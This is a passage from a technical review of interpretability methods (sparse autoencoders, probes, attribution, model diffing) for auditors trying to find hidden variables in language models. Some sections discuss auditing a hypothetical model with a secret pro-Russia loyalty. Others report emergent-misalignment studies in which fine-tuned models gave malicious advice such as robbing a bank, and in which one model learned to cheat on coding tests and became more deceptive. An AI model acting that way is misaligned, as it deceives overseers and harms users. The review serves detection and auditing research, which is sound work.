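Every mask in the table was trained on the same kind of data as DAS: pairs that vary a named variable, with the expected output for each swap. The only difference is that DAS uses these labels to build a subspace, whereas a mask uses them to pick from existing directions. A score of 80.2% therefore means that the factor analyzers' list contains directions that, once correctly picked, control the position of the answer fairly well. It doesn't show whether anyone reading the list would have noticed those directions or realized that the model tracks the position at all.

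Choosing the layer also depends on labels. On Gemma-2, the factor analyzers scored 36% for answer position in one layer and 80% in the next, but computing those scores required the expected outputs. An investigator with no variable in mind can't compute them, and might spend weeks reading candidates from the wrong layer. The pairs needed for a mask are also enough to run DAS, so an auditor who can write them may as well use DAS.

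The methods also learned from different text. Shafran and colleagues trained their factor analyzers on the benchmark's training prompts, with only 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. When all the prompts are about cities, the continent is one of the main things that varies, so a method that describes the variation is likely to pick it up. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public, general-purpose collections from 2024, before the benchmark. Their latents also had to cover everything else in their training text.

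PCA provides a rough check on how much this matters, because its directions also came from the benchmark's prompts. On multiple choice, PCA beat the SAEs by 13 points on Gemma-2 and 9 on Llama-3.1, even though it learned from only about 100 questions. On cities, it did no better than the SAEs on Gemma-2. Training on the right prompts therefore seems to help with some variables, but it can't explain the whole difference between SAEs and factor analyzers.

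A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same text. Shafran and colleagues trained much larger mixtures on general text, but used them for steering and interpreting regions and fitted new ones for the benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether a general-purpose mixture would represent a city's continent in such a usable form.

Mueller and colleagues challenge the usefulness of SAEs only "for known causal variables". This is compatible with the argument that SAEs are more useful for discovery, but is not evidence for it.

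### Reading and steering with known concepts

Probing experiments, which require only reading a concept, suggest the same conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 labeled datasets to compare ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B activations with probes on SAE latents. For each dataset, the SAE probes used the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They then tried several kinds of probe, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result.

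With plenty of balanced data, adding the SAE probe to the methods available for selection slightly lowered average performance. It was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled, but found no average gain in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often transferred worse to new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on French text.

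A few results favor SAEs. A single SAE latent for ungrammatical text did better than an ordinary probe on sentences that a standard grammar dataset had mislabeled. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but their SAE probes used every token in the text and the ordinary probes used only one. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the SAE probes access to every token, those probes won on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when both kinds could use every token.

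*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' latents, so each concept supposedly had its own latent. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The table gives average scores for some of the methods. For detection, 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and depend on whether the text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

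| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first two rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the latent with labeled examples closed about 90% of the detection gap to the best method, so the dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the written description pointed to a different latent. This is worrying for discovery, because an auditor who can't name a concept has no labeled examples and has to rely on descriptions like these. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to descriptions that cover individual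 tokens and miss broader ideas.

Labels did not improve SAE steering. Latents chosen with labeled examples steered slightly worse than latents chosen by their descriptions, and the ordinary probe steered worse still, although it was excellent at detection. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept is evidently a bad way to find the ones that control it.

Later work, including Jørgensen and Hansen's better choice of latents, has narrowed the steering gap but not closed it. Shafran and colleagues steered by moving activations toward the center of a region, and scored about twice the SAEs' median on Gemma-2 and about a third above it on Llama-3.1. Prompting and the direction trained for both tasks still scored higher.

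### What a test of discovery would need

The benchmark keeps a private set of test examples so that nobody can tune a method to them, but participants know which variable to look for. In a test of discovery, they would not. They would receive the model and perhaps some ordinary text, with no counterfactual pairs, expected outputs or hints about the layer. They would then submit a ranked list of candidate variables, each with a description and a location in the activations.

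The test would need separate scores for naming the variable and locating it. For naming, a judge could compare each description in the ranked list with a written statement of the withheld variable and record the rank of the first match. An SAE might contain a perfect latent for the variable but rank it 5,000th, which would score highly on the current benchmark but be useless to someone with time to check only 20 candidates. For locating, the testers could run interchange interventions at the proposed location, using pairs the investigator never saw.

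One could fairly easily turn the multiple-choice task into a test of finding a variable that is not known in advance. An investigator would receive the questions and the activations, list candidate variables, and succeed if the list included "position of the correct answer". But a person could guess that variable from the format of the questions alone. The test would therefore need a comparison group that sees only the model's inputs and outputs and makes the same number of guesses. It would also need models that lack the variable, because otherwise a method that always reports something suspicious would look successful.

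The testers also have to be sure that the model uses the variable. The addition task shows that they can be wrong about this even when the variable seems obvious, since the models apparently may not carry digits as people do. The usual solution is to train a model to have a particular tendency without telling the investigators what it is, as in trials on models with hidden behaviors.

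## Choosing candidates from the list

An investigator with a dictionary of 16,384 latents may have time to test only 20 of them properly. To choose those 20, investigators usually rank the latents by how closely their activity follows the behavior of interest, then read descriptions of the top ones. This works well for finding hypotheses about text, but it is much less reliable for finding latents that control a model's output, because a latent can correlate with a behavior without affecting it.

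### Selecting latents that predict a target

In the headline study described earlier, Movva, Peng and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on representations of the texts, selected the latents that best predicted a target such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. Their SAEs were small, with 32 to 4,096 latents.

The selection step uses lasso, a form of regression that minimizes

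(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*yᵢ* − *β*·*zᵢ*)² + λ(|*β*₁| + |*β*₂| + …)

where *yᵢ* is the target for text *i*, *zᵢ* is the list of latent strengths on that text, and *β* contains a weight for each latent. The penalty makes most of the weights exactly 0. A larger λ removes more latents, so the investigator can raise it until only 20 remain. If two latents carry the same information, lasso tends to keep just one, which leaves room for other ideas.

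A single regression can rank a latent highly by chance, so *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks each latent by its median position across several regressions. Before fitting them, it filters out noisy latents and keeps the 16 to 256 whose average activity differs most between two classes of text.

Movva and colleagues compared their procedure with a topic model and two methods that rely more on language models. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, which covered what makes people click on headlines, what lowers a restaurant's rating, and what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress. The table shows how many held up on new data.

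| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE procedure | Selects latents, then describes them | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Trains a network to predict the target, then describes its neurons | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Groups the texts into topics | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | Prompts a language model with labeled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

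The SAE procedure takes little compute because a language model only reads texts for the selected latents, whereas NLParam and HypoGeniC use one to label every training text. Prompting did slightly better at predicting restaurant ratings, but partly by using hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. The SAE procedure produced hypotheses about food poisoning and dishonest business practices. The comparison used GPT-4o, so newer language models may have narrowed the gap.

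### What thousands of tests produce by chance

Suppose an investigator tests each of 16,384 latents for a connection with a behavior, at the usual 5% significance level. Even if no latent has any connection, about 0.05 × 16,384 = 819 will pass by chance. If ten latents really are connected and all ten pass, the investigator has about 829 candidates, of which roughly 1% are real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each latent must then pass at a level of about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. A latent's measured effect has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 2 for a single test, so an effect that would just pass a single test needs almost six times as much data to pass the corrected one.

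Held-out data can make the correction much milder. The investigator uses one part of the data to choose 20 latents and the rest to test them. The correction then covers only 20 tests, so the corrected level is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and an effect has to be only about 3 standard errors from zero. Movva and colleagues used this threshold, and 45 of their 60 hypotheses passed. Chance can't explain that many, because only about 0.15 would be expected to pass if none of the hypotheses were real.

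The two parts of the data must be separate. The same headline sometimes appeared in several click experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure no headline was in both parts. An auditor who puts one wording of a policy question in the first part and a paraphrase in the second would test the latents on almost the same data twice.

When data are too scarce to split, an investigator can keep all the latents and use tests built for large numbers of variables. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* does this with an SAE trained on other text, without first filtering its latents by the outcome. An investigator can also accept some false positives but limit their share of the selected latents, called the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes doing this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents that vary together as the real ones do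 but add no information about the target. The investigator keeps a latent only if it predicts the target better than its copy by a sufficient margin. The number of copies that predict better than their originals shows roughly how many of the selected latents are false positives. The method guarantees the limit on the false discovery rate only if the copies are distributed like the real latents. In practice, the paper draws them from a normal distribution, a doubtful match for latents that are 0 on most texts.

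None of these corrections removes a real but misleading association. In the Congress data, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, probably because Republicans held the Senate majority and managed its schedule. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other known variables. If slanted answers tend to be longer, an auditor could use this to find latents that predict slant among answers of similar length. As with the multi-task version of distributed alignment search, the auditor has to know which variables to list.

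### Errors in the descriptions

Investigators usually choose which latents to test by reading their descriptions, so a bad description can lead them to overlook a good latent. Descriptions are typically only 10 to 20 tokens long (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), which leaves little room for detail.

The same latent can get very different descriptions. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 latents that predicted restaurant ratings. They scored each description by how well it separated 100 texts that activated the latent strongly from 100 that activated it weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best description of a typical latent scored 0.79 and the worst 0.53. Together, the 20 best descriptions explained 76% of the variation in ratings on new reviews, and the 20 worst explained 61%.

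The best description of one latent, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst description of the same latent, about an attempt by the restaurant to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%. Anyone who saw only the worst description would have dropped a useful latent.

Movva and colleagues also show how much a description can lose. Let *S* be the difference in the average target, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. Let *S*′ be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. Then

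*S*′ ≥ *S* − δ

For a latent that is active on few texts, δ is approximately 1 minus the overlap between the two groups. The overlap is the share of active texts that fit the description or the share of fitting texts that activate the latent, whichever is smaller. If *S* is 0.30, a difference of about 0.2 is guaranteed for the description when the overlap is 90%, but no difference is guaranteed when the overlap is 60%.

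A description is often too narrow because the texts that activate a latent most strongly tend to share some extra detail. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, a latent for European leaders could get the description "articles about Napoleon". Sampling from a wider range of strong activations helps, but someone still has to judge how specific the description should be. Other descriptions are too broad. For example, Jiang and colleagues list the hypothesis that a model's responses use punctuation marks at the end of a sentence, phrase or code block, which is true of most writing.

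A description that is too narrow may be the more dangerous error for an auditor. Suppose a latent responds to anything that affects Russia's interests, but its strongest examples all concern the war in Ukraine. The auditor reads "discusses the war in Ukraine", sees nothing odd about a model representing this, and moves on. In the restaurant study, generating three descriptions and keeping the best raised the average score by 0.04. Reading some of the weaker examples would probably help more here, since the description leaves those texts out.

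### Why a good predictor can be the wrong latent to edit

Editing a latent can have no effect even when the latent passes every statistical test and has an accurate description. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on how latents vary with behavior do not, in general, determine what an edit will do.

Let *H* be the model's activations on a prompt, *F*(*H*) an output of interest, and Δ(*H*) an edit added to the activations. The output might be the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The gradient ∇*F*(*H*) gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activations changes. The intervention attribution is

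α(Δ) = E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)]

where E is the average over prompts. It estimates the edit's average effect by treating the output as a straight line near each activation.

Let *V* be the subspace spanned by the differences between observed activations, and let *ū* be the average edit. By the proposition, if *ū* lies partly outside *V*, the observed activations and outputs are consistent with every possible value of α(Δ), so they don't even determine whether the edit raises or lowers the output.

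To see why, take any direction *ζ* perpendicular to *V* and any observed activation *x*₁, and define a second function:

*G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + *ζ* · (*x* − *x*₁)

For every observed *x*, the difference *x* − *x*₁ lies in *V*, so the added term is 0 and *G* gives the same output as *F*. Every correlation, significance test and probe therefore gives the same result for both functions. But the attribution under *G* is α(Δ) + *ū*·*ζ*, which can be any number depending on the length and sign of *ζ*.

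Suppose an investigator has observed the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs of 2, 4 and 6. The output could be twice the first number, or twice the first number minus five times the second. Both rules fit perfectly because the second number has always been 0. If the investigator adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, the output rises by 1.2 under the first rule and falls by 2.8 under the second.

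The proof assumes that the investigator can't rule out functions like *G*, but someone with access to the model's weights can do so by computing the gradient directly. More varied prompts would also help, since they enlarge *V*. In the experiments, about 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside *V*, partly because Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. Each group of such prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between them spanned at most 10 dimensions, while the models' activations have between 768 and 4,096.

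A probe can also mislead when the edit stays within the observed range. Guo and colleagues split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution into three parts, which correspond to these problems:

- **Curvature.** If the activation is a single number *x* that is either −1 or 1, and the output is *x*³, a line through the two outputs has a slope of 1. The output's actual slope at both points is 3.
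- **Companions.** If two numbers are always equal and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first will find a strong relationship, but editing the first changes nothing.
- **Uneven edits.** Removing a latent changes the activation most where the latent is strongest, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those same prompts.

### How well gradients predict real edits

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on four model-SAE pairs and 11 tasks, such as naming a country's language, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They selected latents with FDFI, which scores how much each latent helps predict the answer after allowing for latents that vary together. They then set each selected latent to 0 at every token except the first and compared the change in the output with the two predictions. The error columns are in standard deviations of the output.

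| Model | Latents in the SAE | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The probe scored worse than guessing, at 17% to 35%, mostly because of how its predictions were scored. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that was inactive there, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. A better probe would not have fixed the failure, though. Probes that averaged over the whole prompt largely avoided the last-token problem, but they still overstated effects by roughly 3 to 18 times relative to the gradient's predictions, and predicted a different sign from the gradient in 16% to 54% of cases.

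A latent's rank can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's answer. After the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal changed the activations four times as much. The 23rd-ranked latent had therefore been suppressing the right answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely. But Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, by a rule that required attribution to have done better. On a similar prompt about Italy, removing the same 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Italian" only from 0.622 to 0.629.

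Comparisons across all the tasks are better evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers used some of the prompts to choose a set of up to ten latents by each method, then removed each set on other prompts. In all 28 cases, the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the size of the probe's coefficient. They also beat FDFI's sets in 23 cases, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and attribution's overall advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. Attribution has a built-in advantage because it selects latents for the same effect that the comparison measures, but this is the effect an investigator wants when looking for a latent that changes a particular output.

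Gradients also take little compute. For a given prompt, one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradient) predicts the effect of removing each latent, so an investigator can rank the whole dictionary without removing latents one by one. The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as edits get larger. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's largest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half its size for at least 65% of the latents FDFI had selected.

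An investigator should therefore test the top candidates by actually editing them, and compare the effects with those of editing random latents. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku without using language. Removing its 50 top-ranked SAE latents did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken general damage for evidence of an important mechanism.

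### Attribution needs an output

The investigator has to choose an output before computing its gradient. This was easy in the experiments because every prompt had a right answer. For the model with a secret loyalty, an auditor could use the difference in log-probability between a reply that favors Russia and a neutral one, but the auditor would already have to know that the model favors Russia to write those replies.

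Attribution is more useful to an auditor who has seen the slant but misunderstands its cause. Suppose the auditor has collected slanted answers about NATO and believes NATO triggers them. The auditor can compute the gradient of the slant without specifying a cause, and the latents with the largest attributions may concern Russia instead.

The behavior also has to occur on the chosen prompts. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so its attribution is exactly 0. If no prompt involves Russia's interests, the relevant latent will be at the bottom of the ranking with thousands of irrelevant ones. Measuring a vaguer output, such as any change in the next word, would not solve this problem, and the top-ranked latents would probably be ones for grammar and common words.

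## Using behavior or a second model to narrow the search

An investigator who can't name a variable may still be able to narrow the search by sorting the model's answers into kinds, collecting pairs of texts that differ in ways nobody has labeled, or obtaining an earlier version of the model. Each provides less information than counterfactual pairs, but rules out some of the many descriptions that fit unlabeled activations equally well.

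### Grouping inputs by what the model does

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from groups of inputs on which a model behaves alike. In its example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model tends to answer "yes" for lawyers and doctors and "no" for painters and teachers, whatever their gender. For middle-income occupations, such as accountant and lecturer, it is more likely to answer "yes" for men than for women. The probability of "yes" therefore falls into four ranges, one each for high earners, middle-income men, middle-income women and low earners.

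An investigator could find these groups without knowing that occupation and gender produce them. The method then tries to recover the two variables:

1. Sort the inputs into groups, either by clustering the model's output probabilities or by asking an expert.
2. Choose a small number of coordinates, *d*, and add a network *τ* that compresses the model's final-layer activation into *d* numbers.
3. Train *τ* so that a linear classifier can predict the group from these numbers. This discards details of the biography that have nothing to do with the answer.
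4. For each pair of groups, find a change in one coordinate that turns some input in one group into some input in the other.

For groups *k* and *l*, the last step minimizes

min ‖*τ*(*x*′) − *τ*(*x*) − *δₖₗ*‖²

over sampled inputs *x* from group *k* and *x*′ from group *l*. The change *δₖₗ* is a list of *d* numbers with only one nonzero entry, and each coordinate has to serve as the changed one for at least one pair of groups.

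In the income example, middle-income men and middle-income women need to differ only in gender, and middle-income men and low earners need to differ only in occupation. A middle-income man and a low-earning woman differ in both, but the method needs only one pair that differs only in occupation, such as a middle-income man and a low-earning man.

Goyal and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions:

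- The probability of each group *c* is proportional to exp(*w_c*·*z*), where *z* lists the values of the true variables and *w_c* is a set of weights for that group.
- For every variable, there are two groups between which it is the only one that has to change. Swapping in its value from the other group moves some inputs into that group, and swapping any other single variable never does.

If both hold, the learned coordinates match the true variables except for their order and scale. One coordinate will track gender and the other occupation, but the investigator still has to work out which is which.

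The proof is fairly short. If there are more groups than variables, the first assumption implies that the learned coordinates are a linear mix of the true ones, *ẑ* = *Az* + *b*. Now take two inputs that differ only in true variable *r*, by an amount *p*, and only in learned coordinate *s*, by an amount *q*. Writing *eᵣ* for a list with a 1 in position *r* and 0 elsewhere, this gives

*A*(*p* *eᵣ*) = *q* *eₛ*

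so column *r* of *A* has only one nonzero entry. Repeating this for every variable leaves a matrix that can only reorder and rescale. The proof also has to rule out that the method matched the wrong inputs, and for this it uses the condition that no other single swap would work.

If moving between two groups always required changing both gender and occupation, a single coordinate that mixed them would satisfy the one-change rule. Training could then succeed with the wrong coordinates. The first assumption would still guarantee that these coordinates were some mix of the true variables, but it would not determine which mix. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether the one-change assumption holds for a real model.

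The method also needs enough kinds of behavior. An auditor who can sort policy answers only into "slanted" and "neutral" can recover at most one coordinate. If the slant depends on both Russia's interests and the policy setting, the auditor would need finer grades of slant to separate the two.

### What the behavior groups recovered

Goyal and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by mixing known factors. They compared it with plain autoencoding, which compresses the data and tries to rebuild them, and with autoencoding plus group prediction. The table gives the average correlation between each true factor and its best-matching coordinate. The last three rows use activations from language models run on real biographies.

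| Data | Autoencoding | Autoencoding + prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, linear mixing | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Two factors, nonlinear mixing | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Three factors, nonlinear mixing | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Biographies, DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Biographies, Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

A coordinate that mixes two unrelated factors equally has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so 0.76 is not much better than equal mixing. Predicting the groups helps on the biographies because it identifies which of the many things in a text matter. The one-change rule then separates gender from occupation.

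In the biography experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated the income judgments from the true gender and occupation, so the results show that one can recover these factors from the activations, not that the models use them. They also chose the size of the added network by how well it separated the true factors on validation data, which an investigator who didn't know the factors couldn't do.

They also compared the method with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Llama activations, using a disentanglement score that is 1 when each coordinate captures only one factor. Their method scored 0.86. The two SAE latents that best predicted the behavior group scored at most 0.49 in any layer of the smaller SAEs, and averaged 0.08. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best latent for each factor, the score reached only 0.76. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as the researchers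 partly concede, because the SAEs were not trained to predict the groups. Limiting an SAE to two latents also disadvantages it if it splits "high-income occupation" into latents for lawyers, doctors and so on.

They studied refusal in Llama-3.1-8B as a case without known factors. They collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only look harmful, then sorted them into three groups by the model's probability of refusing. The method learned two coordinates, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. With prediction alone, the kinds of prompt also formed clusters, but neighboring clusters differed in both coordinates.

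This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen prompts that varied in harmfulness, so it isn't surprising that they recognized harmfulness in the result. They did not test whether changing either coordinate inside the model changed refusals, and they left steering to future work. By the standard of an interchange intervention, these are candidate variables that nobody has localized yet.

### Learning from pairs that differ in unknown ways

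*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts instead of groups of behavior. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, color and texture but share a shape and an object. Users don't have to specify which concepts differ, or how many.

A sparse shift autoencoder rebuilds the difference between the two activations. For activations *a* and *a*′, let *v* = *a*′ − *a*. A linear encoder turns *v* into a list of changes *s*, and a linear decoder turns *s* back into an estimate *v̂*. Training minimizes

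‖*v* − *v̂*‖², with the average of |*s*₁| + |*s*₂| + … no larger than β

Whatever the two texts share cancels out here, so the dictionary has to represent only what changed, rather than everything in a text as an ordinary SAE must.

Suppose appeal changes in some pairs and color in others. Each change takes one number to describe with the correct directions and two with directions rotated by 45 degrees, so sparsity favors the correct directions. But if appeal and color always change together by the same amount, one combined direction can describe the change with one number while the correct directions need two, so sparsity favors the wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues make this point in a later position paper using sentiment and topic, which the method can't separate if every pair changes both.

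The formal condition is that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change every other concept. Even pairs that each change all but one of the concepts can satisfy this. The proof also assumes that the model stores concepts linearly, that there are no more varying concepts than numbers in an activation, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. The last assumption does not fit well with a switch between two grammatical genders.

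On Gemma-2-2B, the method's largest advantage came on a set of single words with correlated concepts. Its coordinates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.58 for a public SAE and 0.77 for a probe trained on labels. On longer texts the advantage over the SAE was smaller, and the probe did best:

| Dataset | Public SAE | Sparse shift autoencoder | Probe with labels |
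|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The experiments used pairs from existing steering datasets, whose designers had already decided what should differ. Joshi and colleagues say one could in practice pair any two prompts at random. But two random policy questions differ in country, topic, tone, length and much else, and could easily vary in more concepts than the theory allows.

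Someone also has to match the directions to concepts afterward. To steer the model's use of gendered pronouns, Joshi and colleagues chose the direction that correlated best with gender labels. When there are no labels, they suggest adding each direction in turn and reading the model's output. They used as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which for Gemma-2-2B means trying 2,304. When they used more directions than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the directions matched the true concepts substantially less well. Recovering the concepts cleanly and controlling the output may therefore be less closely linked than the theory suggests.

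### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If an investigator suspects that recent training introduced the variable, they can compare the model with the version from before that training. This rules out much of what the two versions share, including most of the model's knowledge of language and facts.

Emergent misalignment, a well-studied case, can arise when developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang's team, at OpenAI, got the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health and personal finance. One model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user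 asked for quick ways to make money.

"Insecure code" describes the training data but doesn't explain why the model became malicious in general. Wang and colleagues looked for the missing variable in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen.
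3. They added each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten latents were most active.

Wang and colleagues called the latent with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" latent because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice of any kind strengthens the characters who would give it.

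The ranking by activity was only a rough guide. The toxic persona latent came 10th, but the other nine latents ranked between 31st and 573rd. An auditor who tested just the top 20 would have found only one of the ten, although in this case it was the most important one.

### What the two routes to misalignment required

Soligo and colleagues found a direction for the same behavior without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team averaged a misaligned model's activations over misaligned responses and subtracted the average over aligned responses. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

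Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use a similar recipe with 50 prompts, each with one response of either kind:

*v* = (1/50) Σᵢ (average activation on misaligned response *i* − average activation on aligned response *i*)

They caution that *v* may also capture differences in content or style. They tested *v* by using it to pick five attention heads in each of three fine-tuned models, then replacing those heads' outputs with the original model's. In the model trained on risky financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13%, compared with 55% when they replaced random heads. The effect was weaker for medical advice, where misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23%, compared with 34% for random heads. The test used only nine prompts.

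| What the investigator needed | SAE comparison | Labeled responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | Yes, to rank the latents | No, except to test the direction |
| Prompts that bring out the behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Judgments of which answers are misaligned | Yes, to test the latents | Yes, to compute the direction |
| A trained SAE | Yes | No |
| What came out | Ten latents to interpret | One direction, already labeled "misaligned" |

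Both teams already knew that the models were misaligned. The SAE comparison also showed that the behavior involves toxic and sarcastic characters, which they had not specified in advance. The labeled responses gave a usable direction with much less work, but that direction could only separate the categories chosen for labeling.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents using activity on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor with the training data could perhaps have found them by reading descriptions, before anyone had seen a malicious answer. But the researchers don't know how well an auditor could then test which latents matter without a measure of the behavior.

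A known latent can also give an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already noticeably more active, although the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored 0%, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Later studies mostly support the persona explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the SAE comparison on four open-weight models and again found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters. Steering an aligned model with a single latent caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

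If the hypothesis is a persona, one can also search for the variable before any bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the described speaker. Removing the resulting subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. However, removing it during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the subspace isn't specific to broad misalignment.

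*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on stable internal signs of misalignment. In its experiments, activations drifted back and forth during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to repair the models almost at once. Length could plausibly confound any before-and-after comparison. For example, the model trained on risky financial advice in the study by Kempf and colleagues also wrote much shorter replies, so some of the latents that changed most may have reflected length. Steering tests help to remove such latents.

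### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The methods above use either prompts that bring out the behavior or data from the training that caused it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) needed neither. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

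They then interpreted the average difference using Patchscope, which inserts the difference into the model while the model processes a simple prompt, and records which words become likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary requests, which made its answers resemble the training data.

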